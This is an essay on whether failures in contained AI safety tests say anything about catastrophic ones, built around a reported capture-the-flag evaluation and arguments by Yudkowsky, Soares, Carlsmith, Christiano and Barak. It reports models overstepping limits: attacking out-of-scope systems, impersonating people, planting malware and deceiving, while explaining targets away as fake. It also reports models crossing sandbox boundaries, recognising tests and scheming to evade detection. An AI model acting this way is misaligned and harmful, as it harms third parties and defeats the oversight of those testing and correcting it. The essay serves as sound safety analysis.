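# Can a small failure in a contained AI test stand in for a catastrophic one?

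## What a contained test is, and four things a failure in it might show

AI developers test their models for dangerous behaviour before release. Much of this testing is contained, meaning that it takes place in an environment built to keep the AI system's effects from reaching the outside world. Testers watch for deception, sabotage, attempts to break out and similar conduct. People disagree about how much a small failure in such a test reveals about a far larger one, which nobody could safely stage.

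In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published results from a test based on a capture-the-flag exercise, a format used to train human security experts. Someone hides a piece of secret data, the "flag", on a machine in a practice network, and the player has to break in and fetch it. In this test the player was an AI agent, a system that can use tools and take a long series of actions towards a goal with little or no human oversight. The instructions specified which systems the agent could attack, but Anthropic made the flag reachable only through systems outside that scope. A well-behaved agent would have reported that the exercise was broken.

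Over 150 runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them. Anthropic's definition covers faking an identity, planting a malicious piece of software, deceiving a person and breaking into a third party's system. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, crossed the same line in 31% and 33% of runs. None of the victims existed. An automated auditor, itself an AI system, supplied the make-believe internet and the people on it. (Anthropic built the test after Claude models in earlier exercises had reached the systems of real organisations.)

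The enclosure around such an agent is usually called a sandbox. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines sandboxing as restricting a system's ability to directly affect the external world, for instance by limiting its internet access or its permission to change files. Containment is a wider term that also covers the organisational barriers around the sandbox, such as staff who check every path to the internet before a run starts, monitors that halt the run if the agent probes the boundary, and rules for outside firms that host the exercise. Containment was simple in the September test because the simulated internet had no real one behind it. Many other exercises use working machines on a closed network, where a single wrong setting can leave a way out of the network.

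### What the tests measure, and why the safeguards come off

A contained test can measure two different properties, capability and propensity. Capability is what a system can do when it tries. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this definition, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Propensity is how readily a system does something in given circumstances. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates the difference with a system that communicates very well but has little tendency to manipulate. Such a system may do badly on persuasion tasks, but the low score wouldn't mean it lacks skill.

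Misalignment is a kind of propensity. Bengio and colleagues use the word for an AI's tendency to use its abilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A model that could break into a hospital's network but never does so unasked is capable without being misaligned in that respect. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) predicts that propensities will matter more as models improve, because a lack of skill will prevent harm less often.

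The two properties also explain why developers often switch off a product's normal safeguards for the test. Those safeguards include classifiers, programs that read an exchange and block it when it looks dangerous. Anthropic ran the cyber classifiers from its public models over the records of three capture-the-flag exercises, and each one triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). They were working as intended, since the instructions were to hack into something. But a test with the classifiers on would mostly measure the classifiers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the goal of removing them is to find out what the underlying model can do, and adds that this is safe only if the containment holds.

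Some testers go further and use a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the trained habit of refusing harmful requests. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors. The worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, and removing the refusals brings that bound closer to the model's true worst case. But the tested model is then more likely to cause harm than the one the public gets, so its failure rate can't be taken as the product's.

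### Four inferences from one result

In a catastrophic failure, a powerful AI system causes vast, irreversible harm, such as permanent loss of human control. No one can run that as an experiment, so people use small failures in tests as evidence about it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes safety evaluation in general as an inference from performance in a test to conditions that the test did not include. A test failure might show that a catastrophic failure is possible, how often one would happen, what would cause it, or how severe it would be. Evidence for one of these conclusions can be useless for another.

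Showing that something is possible takes the least evidence. One bad run out of the 150 would have been enough to establish that a Claude model will, in some circumstances, attack outsiders to finish an exercise, and that safety training does not rule this out. For a catastrophe, the system would also have to be able to do damage on an enormous scale and defeat the people trying to stop it, and the September test included neither. Casper and colleagues draw the same line for experiments on self-copying and resistance to shutdown, which they treat as early evidence about particular component capabilities and not as evidence that current systems can cause a full loss of control. Anthropic's result also establishes a component, in this case a propensity to cross a stated limit for the sake of a task.

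Rates are much harder. It is tempting to read 82% as "Mythos 5 does this most of the time", but the figure holds for one set of circumstances. The overall rate in real use is a sum over all the circumstances that a system meets:

P(failure) = Σ P(circumstance) × P(failure | circumstance)

The test estimates the second factor for a single term of that sum. With 150 independent runs, the 95% margin of error on 82% is about six percentage points, so the estimate is fairly precise. The test does not estimate the first factor, which is how often agents meet the situation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents meet an impossible task with a forbidden way round it once in every 10,000 jobs. Then 82% would mean 82 severely harmful episodes per million jobs. If they met one in every 100 jobs, it would mean 8,200. Anthropic states that it does not know how often the relevant conditions arise.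 It also thinks its percentages are probably too high even for the scenario itself, because the auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour.

Moving to a neighbouring scenario changes the numbers a great deal. Anthropic put the same models through simulated software and data work that they could not complete without probing or breaking the boundary of a sandbox:

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary in other work |
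|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns count different acts, so the rates are not strictly comparable, but the order of the models is more informative. Mythos 5.1 has the third-highest rate in the first column and the lowest in the second, while Sonnet 4.6 moves from the middle to the top. Adding pressure also changes the results. In *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that offers models dangerous tools and records whether they use them, two OpenAI models misbehaved in only 2.2% and 7.8% of standard cases. Under added pressure, models with such low starting rates misbehaved in as many as 59.3% of cases. All these figures are rates of misconduct. Estimating the rate of catastrophe would also require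 knowing how often such misconduct leads to one, which the tests do not measure.

In every run where a model did severe harm, its written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. For Mythos 5, 76% of those runs took the whole environment to be simulated. In the other 24%, the model accepted that the infrastructure was real but explained away the people on it as bots or actors. The environment was in fact simulated, so there are at least two possible explanations for the harm. Perhaps the model attacked because it had correctly recognized the simulation, in which case it might have left outsiders alone on a real network. Or perhaps the model, stuck on an impossible task, settled on whichever reading of the evidence let it carry on. That habit would be just as strong on a real network, where the convenient reading is false. Anthropic suspects the second explanation for Mythos 5,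 but it did not run the follow-up analyses on these simulated runs that might have separated the two. Measuring the 82% figure more precisely would not separate them either.

By contrast, a companion experiment provides decent evidence on cause but almost none on rate. Anthropic simulated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and kept the technical steps easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. None of the eight production models in the table carried out the attack in any run, but a variant of Opus 4.8 did so in 38% of runs. Anthropic had trained that variant on tasks that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a task to collect its reward. The ordinary Opus 4.8 never attacked, so the extra training is the likely cause. The 38% figure doesn't describe how often any model attacks outside the laboratory, because the variant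 exists only for research.

The September test provides no evidence about the remaining question, severity. The label "severely harmful" describes the kind of act, judged as though the surroundings were real. No outsiders were harmed, and none could have been, whatever the model did. To estimate the damage from a real malicious package, one would need to know how many people install software from the registry in question and how quickly its staff remove bad uploads. The 150 simulated attacks provide no information about either. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, so even a perfect estimate of the rate would leave severity unmeasured.

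### Passes and failures carry over differently

Much of the writing on the limits of AI testing is about whether good behaviour in a test carries over to a powerful system in the world. Whether bad behaviour carries over is a separate question, but writers often treat the two as one. Both questions come up in Anthropic's post. The company's audits before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree, so the apparent good behaviour in them did not carry over. Anthropic is also cautious about how far the bad behaviour in its simulations generalises to the real world.

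A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes a pass uninformative. Casper and colleagues report that Claude 4.6 remarked on being evaluated so often during tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that Apollo could not treat its results as reliable evidence of alignment. A model may also behave worse in a test because it believes the targets aren't real, and then a failure overstates the danger. Even without these problems, a pass is reassuring only if the good behaviour holds in every circumstance that matters, including ones nobody thought to test, whereas a failure is worrying if the bad behaviour recurs in just one of them. So even if passes prove little, it would take much more argument to show that failures do too.

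In some fields both carry over well enough that nobody has to distinguish between them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses car safety as the example in his essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. Manufacturers' crash tests give a pretty good indication of what would happen in a real crash. Drivers then try the car on quiet roads, where they will probably notice a faulty steering wheel. If a fault is missed, the worst result tends to be a handful of accidents, after which the manufacturer recalls the car, changes the design and tests it again. This works because the car meets much the same forces in a crash test as in a real crash, and it cannot detect whether it is on a test track or a motorway.

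Volkswagen programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, and on the road the cars gave off up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that independent tests on real roads helped regulators catch this. He sees no equivalent of the road test for the case that worries him most, an AI system with a real opportunity to take power from humans. He compares the problem to King Lear, whose daughters flattered him while he was dividing his kingdom and showed their contempt once they had it. An AI system that behaves well under human control may stop doing so when that control ends, and there is no straightforward way to check in advance.

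Karnofsky's essay is about apparent success, but he does not dismiss failures. He even welcomes the deliberate creation of AI systems that show early versions of the feared behaviour, which he likens to medical research on lab mice. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky put the worry about passed tests more starkly. They say that researchers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill them, and can never thoroughly test their methods in the conditions that come after. The toy-version argument is about failures, but starts from the same gap between test and reality. Its premises are that a contained test is safe to run only because its designers have left out whatever would let a failure do vast and permanent harm, and that what they left out is exactly what would make a real failure catastrophic. Its conclusion is that a failure in a contained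 test shows only a toy version of the danger.

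## The argument that a contained failure is only a toy version of the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares, who supply most of this argument, work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is a non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every kind of mental work. They aim the argument at people who take comfort from passed tests. Turned on a failed test, it has four premises:

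1. A test is safe to run only if there is a limit on the harm it can do.
2. A catastrophic failure needs conditions that remove the limit: greater capability, real options for doing harm, and wide access to the world.
3. Those conditions change how a system behaves.
4. No tested theory carries results from the limited conditions to the unlimited ones.

The conclusion is that people can learn about a catastrophic failure from one in a contained test, but the contained failure is not a model in the engineer's sense. Engineers can take measurements from a model aircraft and, if they know its scale, work out the forces on the real one. A contained failure is more like a blown fuse, from which an electrician can learn that the wiring has a fault but can't calculate how the house would burn.

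Plex argued briefly in a recorded conversation that small experiments can supply useful data points, but a toy system differs in important ways from an extremely capable one that knows it can defeat you. Plex concluded that you also want a theory you have reason to expect will hold in the real world.

### A safe test needs a limit on its harm

Testers can limit harm by choosing a system too weak to do much damage or by keeping a stronger one away from anything it could damage. Either way, the test's design sets a severity cap, a limit on the harm a failure can do. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since nobody would call a test without such a cap safe. Testers can still misjudge where the cap lies, as they did in the 2026 exercises in which agents reached real organisations.

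The limit also gets harder to maintain as systems improve. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, described the problem in a 2025 essay. He calls a situation dangerous if an AI system in it has a real option of going rogue with catastrophic results. Developers have to train and test a system in safe situations, but it must also behave well in dangerous ones, and if it doesn't, they may not get a second chance. As systems become more capable, people have more reason to test them, but safe situations become scarcer unless control over the systems' options improves to match. A system good enough at manipulation might be dangerous to anyone who has a long conversation with it, and one good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run on most computers.

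Yudkowsky calls the moment when safe testing runs out the "first critical try". It is the first time anyone operates an AI system intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. The phrase appears in his 2022 list of reasons to expect powerful AI to kill everyone, and Carlsmith quotes the passage in an earlier essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems beforehand, but on the critical try they lose the chance to correct a large enough mistake. If people could go back four years after every such catastrophe and start again, he thinks a hundred years of this would show them which ideas worked.

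Carlsmith points out that having only one try is very common and usually harmless. Any action that rests on an assumption is a critical try if disaster would follow from the assumption being false. When he drinks from a new bottle of water, he risks his life on the assumption that it isn't poisoned, and he couldn't learn from being wrong. He drinks anyway because poison is so unlikely. The same goes for running a small scientific experiment beside a supervolcano, provided the evidence shows that it can't set off an eruption. A single try is alarming only when failure is reasonably likely. Carlsmith thinks AI might well be such a case, but having only one try doesn't itself make failure likely, so that claim needs a separate argument.

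### What would remove the limit

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to a "decisive strategic advantage", a position from which an AI system, or a set of them, would succeed in taking over if it tried. Before any AI system has such a position, people can rely on what the systems are unable to do. Afterwards they have to rely on what the systems choose to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of advantage:

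| Kind | What a takeover would require | Prospects of preventing the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries, without help from other AI agents | Possible if the rest of the world stays strong enough to stop any one agent |
| Coordination | A set of agents that are able to coordinate all decide to try | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting the agents off from each other does not prevent it |
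| Long-term correlation | A set of agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

He proposes that people work to prevent any single AI system from ever gaining a unilateral advantage. They would keep power widely spread, including the power that comes from AI, and keep improving defensive technology. If they succeeded, the first critical try that most writers have in mind would never happen, and no lone system would ever be in the conditions that premise 2 describes.

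Such a defence could itself be dangerous. Stopping a superintelligent hacker might take another superintelligent system working on cybersecurity, and a group of such systems might be able to take over if they all joined in. Tools that are not agents, and technology whose workings humans can verify, could do some of the defending. People could also deny the systems any unmonitored channel for coordinating. Even so, Carlsmith thinks that if development continues unabated, some set of agents will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually, so his proposal would rule out only one route to catastrophe.

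The kind of catastrophe people fear determines what a contained test leaves out. To take over alone, an agent would need abilities and options far beyond those of any agent that testers can safely run, but a correlated failure does not require such a capable agent. In Carlsmith's example, an agent escapes from an AI laboratory, copies itself across server farms in one country and starts to gather power. Later, another agent does the same in a different country, perhaps without knowing about the first. If this happens often enough, and people fail to notice and correct it, humans could end up with no control. A war or a natural disaster might set off many such attempts at once by making each more likely to succeed.

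The toy-version argument is weaker for a catastrophe caused by correlated failures than for a takeover by one superintelligence. A contained test would lack the other agents and the weakened world around them, but a failure in it might still be a fair sample of the behaviour involved.

### Why the same system might behave differently

Some alignment researchers use the term "context disaster" for what happens when a system gives good results while it is weak or confined, and bad ones once it is stronger or free. The system's goals need not change in between. Let U measure what the system in effect pursues, and V what people actually want. Suppose that it always takes the available option with the highest expected U, and write a(S) for that option when S is the set of options it has. Count the result of never running the system as V = 0. If a larger set T contains everything in S and some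 further options, both of these can be true:

E[V | a(S)] > 0  and  E[V | a(T)] < 0

Suppose a system in effect pursues a low number of open complaints at a company. While it can only write to customers, its best option may be to solve their problems, but once it also controls the company's website, its best option may be to delete the complaints form. Months of good results before it had that control might have given no hint of this.

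Another route to a context disaster requires the system to understand its own position. If it can foresee that its makers would retrain it after discovering its aims, it has a reason to behave as they wish until they can no longer retrain it. Researchers call the change in behavior that follows a "treacherous turn".

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the premise with a co-worker named Bob. Suppose you are considering making Bob the dictator of your country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. The townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up or refuse him the real job, so his behavior there is a poor guide to whether he would order the army to intimidate parliament once he had real power. In the AI case, "Before"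 is the period in which the AI has no realistic option of killing everyone, and "After" is the period in which it has that option and knows it.

In the example, Bob behaves well. Suppose instead that he starts jailing his critics in the first week. Few people would then give him the country, even though the town's prison was only pretend. Bob might say he was only playing along, and this defence would deserve some thought, because people do things in games that they would never do in earnest. Claude Mythos 5's written reasoning in the September capture-the-flag test contained much the same defence. But Bob's warders would still have learned something about him, though not what he would do with an army, since he didn't have one in the test.

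So premise 3 casts less doubt on failed tests than on passed ones. The treacherous turn explains why a system with bad aims would behave well in a test, but not why a system with good aims would behave badly. A change in the available options does matter for failures, since a catastrophe might involve something the tested system had no means of doing.

### Whether testers can fake the opportunity

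An obvious fix is to make a weak system believe that it could take over, train it not to, and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on systems dim enough to be fooled. Being told you have a weapon also differs from having built it yourself and understanding every part of it. The system that turns down a fake opportunity therefore differs from the one that faces a real opportunity in both its intelligence and what it perceives.

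*What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, another page of the supplement, develops the reply. It considers a proposal to raise an AI system inside a series of larger and larger simulations, so that it never feels sure that it has reached the real world. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to recognise the real world anyway, because the real world contains a plausible account of how the system came to exist and far more computing power than it takes to run the system. The system's own actions would give it other clues. A superhumanly clever trade on a stock market might prompt a billion trades of ordinary human intelligence over the next day, which testers would find very hard to fake. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the evaluation organisation METR, which found that OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being in a test and changed its approach accordingly.

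Yudkowsky and Soares's examples concern a system that can correctly recognize when it is in the real world. Present models may be less reliable at this, if Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 tends to read situations in convenient ways. Such a model's behavior in a simulation would then be a better guide to its behavior outside one than Yudkowsky and Soares allow. Premise 3 could therefore be partly false of present models, even if it is true of a superintelligence that makes no such mistakes.

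### Whether capability grows in steps small enough to learn from

Several researchers deny that there will be a sudden leap from Before to After. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, objects that the book treats AI progress as binary when it has so far been continuous. AI systems have improved steadily, though at an exponential rate, and different skills pass human level at different times. Barak therefore expects no single moment at which a harmless assistant becomes a catastrophic threat. He also expects society to grow stronger as AI improves, since people will use AI for defence and for research on controlling AI.

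In Barak's version of the story there are many Bobs. The current generation does short programming tasks. Later ones do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager with a team of other Bobs, and one may eventually become mayor of a real town. For the catastrophe to arrive without warning, every Bob would have to hide his intentions perfectly while still failing at other tasks. Barak finds this highly unlikely. If things go badly, he expects the harm from AI failures to grow roughly exponentially, starting well before any failure that could kill everyone. He still thinks disaster is possible, because people might see a long series of growing failures, explain each one away, and miss every chance to prevent it.

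Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list. He sees no foreseeable way of building AI that would require a drastic jump from low intelligence to high, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually rises. He also doubts that a system could conceal its abilities for long, because developers constantly train AI to do impressive things and training selects against systems that don't do them. So people will have seen a system do something slightly less impressive before any system can design molecular machinery.

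Gradual growth can still be fast. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that a catastrophe could well be an abrupt coup. He also thinks that going from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisably transformed world is more likely to take years than decades, and might take months. Barak, writing in 2025, read METR's measurements as showing that the length of task AI can complete was quadrupling every year, or doubling every six months. He thought this would leave useful intervals between AI that matches a top human hacker, AI that matches a top team, and AI that matches a leading state. At that rate, researchers would have to notice, understand and fix a failure in less time than many of them now need to publish a paper.

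Yudkowsky replied under Barak's post that continuity is irrelevant. He argued that people can observe and learn from failures on one side of the gap, but failures on the other side kill them. However smoothly AI crosses the gap, lessons from the first side still have to hold on the second. Another commenter compared this to exponential growth, where a tiny change in the rate can reverse the outcome. After a thousand steps, a quantity that shrinks by 1% at each step falls to about 1/23,000 of its starting size, while one that grows by 1% ends up about 21,000 times larger.

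Another commenter modeled the disagreement with invented numbers. In this model, an AI system's chance of succeeding at a takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the system will try as soon as it puts the chance at 23%. Nobody sees anything wrong for 22 days, and then the system makes an all-out attempt. A cautious company might trick the system into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it tries on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. If the company defeats that attempt, it has a real example to study. But if the system waits until it is 99% sure, the same trick would not trigger an attempt until its real chance reached 94%. Nobody knows what the threshold is, or whether the system would use one.

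Barak replied that the model assumes a system that cares only about escaping and taking over, and that it treats AI as one entity when there would be many copies from several companies. Even if each copy calculated its chances correctly, some might get caught. If each of ten attempts had an independent 80% chance of going unnoticed, all ten would go unnoticed only about 11% of the time. But copies of the same AI are hardly independent, and a way of hiding that works for one will probably work for the rest.

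Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher in the same discussion, agreed with Barak that people can probably study scheming in advance, where scheming means that a system hides its aims to gain power later. But he described a case in which this would be hard. In his example, schemers can reliably avoid detection above some level of capability, X, and AI systems could take over at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can study only the schemers below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. Schemers that get caught may differ in important ways from schemers that don't. Close to X, researchers also can't tell whether a treatment removed the scheming or made the system slightly better at hiding it. Greenblatt called this example relatively pessimistic but not totally implausible.

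His case weakens failed tests as evidence more than the example of Bob does. Testers see failures only from systems that could not or would not hide them, so the failures they record become less representative of all failures as systems get better at concealment.

The results so far support Barak's point that failures appear well before catastrophe becomes possible. Models with no prospect of taking over anything have failed tests often and openly, including the September 2026 test. The results have less bearing on Greenblatt's worry, because a model that breaks into a make-believe company to finish an exercise is not biding its time, and its failure provides little information about a system that would.

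### The missing theory

Premise 4 matters most, because a good enough theory would make the other three harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares say that with a sufficiently developed theory of cognition, researchers could read an AI system's mind, predict what state it would enter if it had a real chance to take over, and build simulations that produce a very similar state in the laboratory. But only the theory would connect the laboratory state to the real one, and nobody would have tested the theory on a system that had a real chance to take over. If the system then designed smarter successors, researchers would also need a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next.

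*A Closer Look at Before and After* includes a parable about how much evidence can support an inadequate theory. Aliens offer the people of an earlier Earth great wealth for making one delivery across interstellar space, and destruction if they fail. Scientists discover Newton's mechanics, which makes superb predictions in a thousand different areas, and ask for permission to launch. A regulator ought to refuse, because Newton's theory breaks down near the speed of light. The scientists would think this very unfair, and the only evidence against their theory would be a few small anomalies in astronomy.

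Physics also has a case in which harmless measurements below a threshold successfully predicted what would happen beyond it. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by piling up layers of graphite and uranium. Below a critical size, each neutron leads on average to k new ones, where k is less than 1, and any chain reaction dies out. The pile then multiplies the neutrons from a steady source by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The physicists measured the neutrons as the pile grew and plotted the inverse of the count, which falls towards zero as k approaches 1. From this they predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. They could do so because they knew what to measure and how it behaved near the threshold. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for an AI system's readiness to seize power.

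Carlsmith and Christiano accept that such a theory is missing, but they don't think people are helpless without it. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* separates three claims that are often made together: that people have to get the first critical try right, that they can't learn from a failure at it, and that they can't learn enough beforehand from similar cases with lower stakes. The first two were true of the moon landing, but the third wasn't, because its engineers could practise on cases similar enough to the real one to be suitably confident before they tried it. Whether AI developers can do the same is an open question, and Carlsmith thinks a large part of the worry about first critical tries depends on the answer.

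Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the need to get alignment right on the critical try, which Christiano accepts, with the impossibility of learning about alignment from earlier failures, which he rejects. In 2022 he already saw plenty to learn from, including toy models of alignment failure and standards, which nobody could yet meet, for understanding the inside of a network. Yudkowsky also claims that many problems will stay invisible until it is too late. Christiano replies that researchers can study in advance how AI systems might deceive their makers. If they fail to solve that problem, it will kill them before the hidden problems matter, and if they solve it, they can go on to study the others.

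But Christiano concedes that although failures will offer lessons, nothing will force people to learn them or make clear which experiments are good analogies. People usually settle disputes about method when their failures become impossible to ignore, but he expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. He thinks these obstacles make the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem not much harder.

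Carlsmith's 2025 essay has the most detailed programme of these works for learning from safe cases. Researchers can run an AI system through an enormous number of safe situations at computer speed, which no psychologist can do with a person. When they find worrying behaviour, such as blackmail, they can vary the circumstances one at a time to learn what triggers it. They can retrain the system in different ways and measure how its behaviour changes. They can also study changes that resemble the move from safe to dangerous situations. For example, they could train a system with few permissions, suddenly grant it many more inside the sandbox, and see whether it still behaves well. Developers need good behaviour only in the dangerous situations that the system will actually meet, not in every imaginable one.

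Carlsmith names several gaps in the programme. Testers cannot create some situations even though they would be safe, such as a world in which somebody has cured cancer. Tasks that take months are too slow to repeat in large numbers. Above all, a system that is deliberately misleading its testers can spoil the evidence. He thinks the remaining problem would be much easier if researchers could rule that out, though the move to dangerous situations could still bring surprises. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given a good opportunity, although the friend has never had one. He bases this on everything he knows about his friend and about people in general. Developers know far less about AI systems, and they work with a new one every few months.

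Working with the largest available models narrows part of the gap between a contained failure and a catastrophic one, because some failures may depend on abilities that small models lack. Barak hopes to learn from studying which alignment methods keep working as models grow. A commenter replied that methods often look good under light training but fail under heavier training. That seems a reason to do the work at full scale, even though large models cost more and make it harder to isolate a cause. But a large model in a sandbox still has no real opportunity to take over.

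How much theory people need depends on what they want to infer from a test failure. They need hardly any to show that such conduct is possible. To identify its cause, they need some reason to think that the same mechanism operates in the test and outside it, which careful experiments might supply without a complete theory of minds. To use the failure rate in a test to predict the rate outside it, they need to know how the rate changes with capability and opportunity, which nobody currently knows. So "informs but does not model" is a fair description of the evidence on rate and severity, but it is too pessimistic about possibility.

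### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky's 2002 experiment has the same structure as a contained test, but a person plays the AI. He designed it to answer people who thought they could safely keep a superintelligence in a sealed computer, talk to it by text, and simply refuse to let it out. The AI player exchanges written messages with a second player, the gatekeeper, for at least two hours and tries to persuade the gatekeeper to release the AI.

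Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, against Nathan Russell and then David McFadzean, and both gatekeepers let him out. Arepo (2011) notes in *AI in a box*, a forum post, that each had thought this unlikely beforehand, and that McFadzean had said he didn't think it possible. Yudkowsky would have owed Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had kept him in. The players had agreed on only two rules, secrecy and the minimum time. Yudkowsky later wrote a suggested protocol that forbids the AI player from offering real-world inducements such as money.

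Other people have played since. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports one gatekeeper's defeat. According to its summary of the official rules, the gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, so a trick doesn't count. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports two victories, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI.

The games are good evidence that a person can be talked into opening the box. Several people did so after only a conversation, which counts against the claim that no sensible person ever would. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, which might give it a better chance than he had, but a gatekeeper in the game knows that nothing dangerous will come out and may give way more easily than someone guarding a real box. In the experiment, the change of behaviour described in premise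 3 affects the gatekeeper as well as the prisoner, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

A success rate from these games would mean very little because the players volunteered and chose their opponents, the stakes and rules varied, and players with a surprising result had more reason to write about it. The games show that gatekeepers sometimes hold out and sometimes give in, but not how often.

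The games provide almost no evidence about why gatekeepers gave in, because the players in the first two revealed only the outcome. The cause may have been a clever argument, emotional pressure or something peculiar to the two people involved, and each would call for a different safeguard. Yudkowsky's post *Shut up and do the impossible* quotes baffled readers, one of whom wondered whether the tests were fake. As for severity, no AI existed to do any harm, and opening the box cost Russell ten dollars and McFadzean twenty.

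## Why the size of the harm does not carry over

The gatekeepers lost so little because the players had fixed the price of failure before they began. The designers of a contained test do the same when they set its severity cap. To see what the cap hides, it helps to split expected harm into factors:

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) × E[reach × permanence | success]

Reach is the number of people a successful attempt harms before somebody stops it. Permanence is the share of those people whose harm can't be undone. A ransomware attack that locks the files of a million people has a wide reach, but low permanence if they kept backups.

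Reach and permanence are multiplied before averaging because they tend to rise together. A very large disaster, unlike a small one, may leave too few unharmed people to help with repairs. In an invented example, a successful attack harms either 10 people or 1,000, with equal probability, and the harm is permanent for 1% of the victims in the small case and 50% in the large one. Multiplying the average reach (505) by the average permanence (25.5%) gives about 129 permanently harmed people, but the true average is about 250.

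The September 2026 capture-the-flag test treated the factors very differently:

| Factor | In the September test |
|---|---|
| Chance of an attempt | Measured, for one scenario: Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs |
| Chance that it succeeds | Dependent on how the automated auditor played the victims and their defences |
| Reach | Zero real people, by design |
| Permanence | Nothing to reverse, by design |

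Other tests give better evidence about the chance of success. An exercise on working machines can show whether an agent is able to break into machines of that kind, though not how it would do against an active security team, unless the testers include one. But no safe test can let harm spread as far or become as permanent as it could outside the test, and reach and permanence are what separate a catastrophe from an incident.

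Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly divide the path to catastrophe into four steps: something fails, the effects spread, people fail to stop them, and people fail to recover. Each step needs its own evidence, even once the first has been shown to be possible. They also describe a route that fits the formula badly, in which people could hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they had no realistic way of taking them back. No single attempt would start this process, and it might not involve an acute disaster, so a test that counts attempts would not detect it.

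### What the cap does to an average

Suppose that failures in the world cause harms of very different sizes, and that the sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a common model for quantities in which a few cases dwarf the rest. If the smallest harm is 1, the chance that a harm exceeds x is

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

The number α is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means more very large harms. The true mean is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Now suppose that a test stops every failure when the harm reaches 100, so that anything larger goes into the record as 100. For any α other than 1, the mean of the record is

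E[min(X, 100)] = 1 + (1 − 100^(1−α))/(α − 1)

| Tail exponent | True mean | Mean with the cap | Failures that reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 4.69 | about 1 in 160 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.61 | 1 in 100 |

The cap hardly changes the average harm when the exponent is 2, but when the exponent is 1.1 it leaves out more than half of that average, even though fewer than 1% of failures ever reach the cap. Raising the cap a little wouldn't help much in the second case. The testers would need a cap of nearly four billion to bring the capped mean within 10% of the true mean, compared with a cap of only 5 when the exponent is 2.

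They might instead estimate the exponent from the harms below the cap and calculate the rest. But if they had 150 failures and the estimate came out at 1.1, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.18 either way. At the top of that range the true mean is about 4.6, and at the bottom it is infinite. (Real harm can't be infinite, because there is only so much to lose. If each unit is one death and at most 8 billion people can die, the range runs from about 4.6 to roughly 65.)

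Even this very wide range depends on the assumption that the tail continues beyond the cap in the same pattern as below it, and no amount of capped data can support that assumption. In the case with an exponent of 1.1, if the harms below 100 stayed the same and every harm that reached the cap were exactly 100, the mean would be 4.69. If every harm that reached the cap were instead a million, the mean would be about 6,300. The test would record 100 for those harms either way, so running it more often would not help to distinguish the two cases. That would require knowledge from another source about harms above 100.

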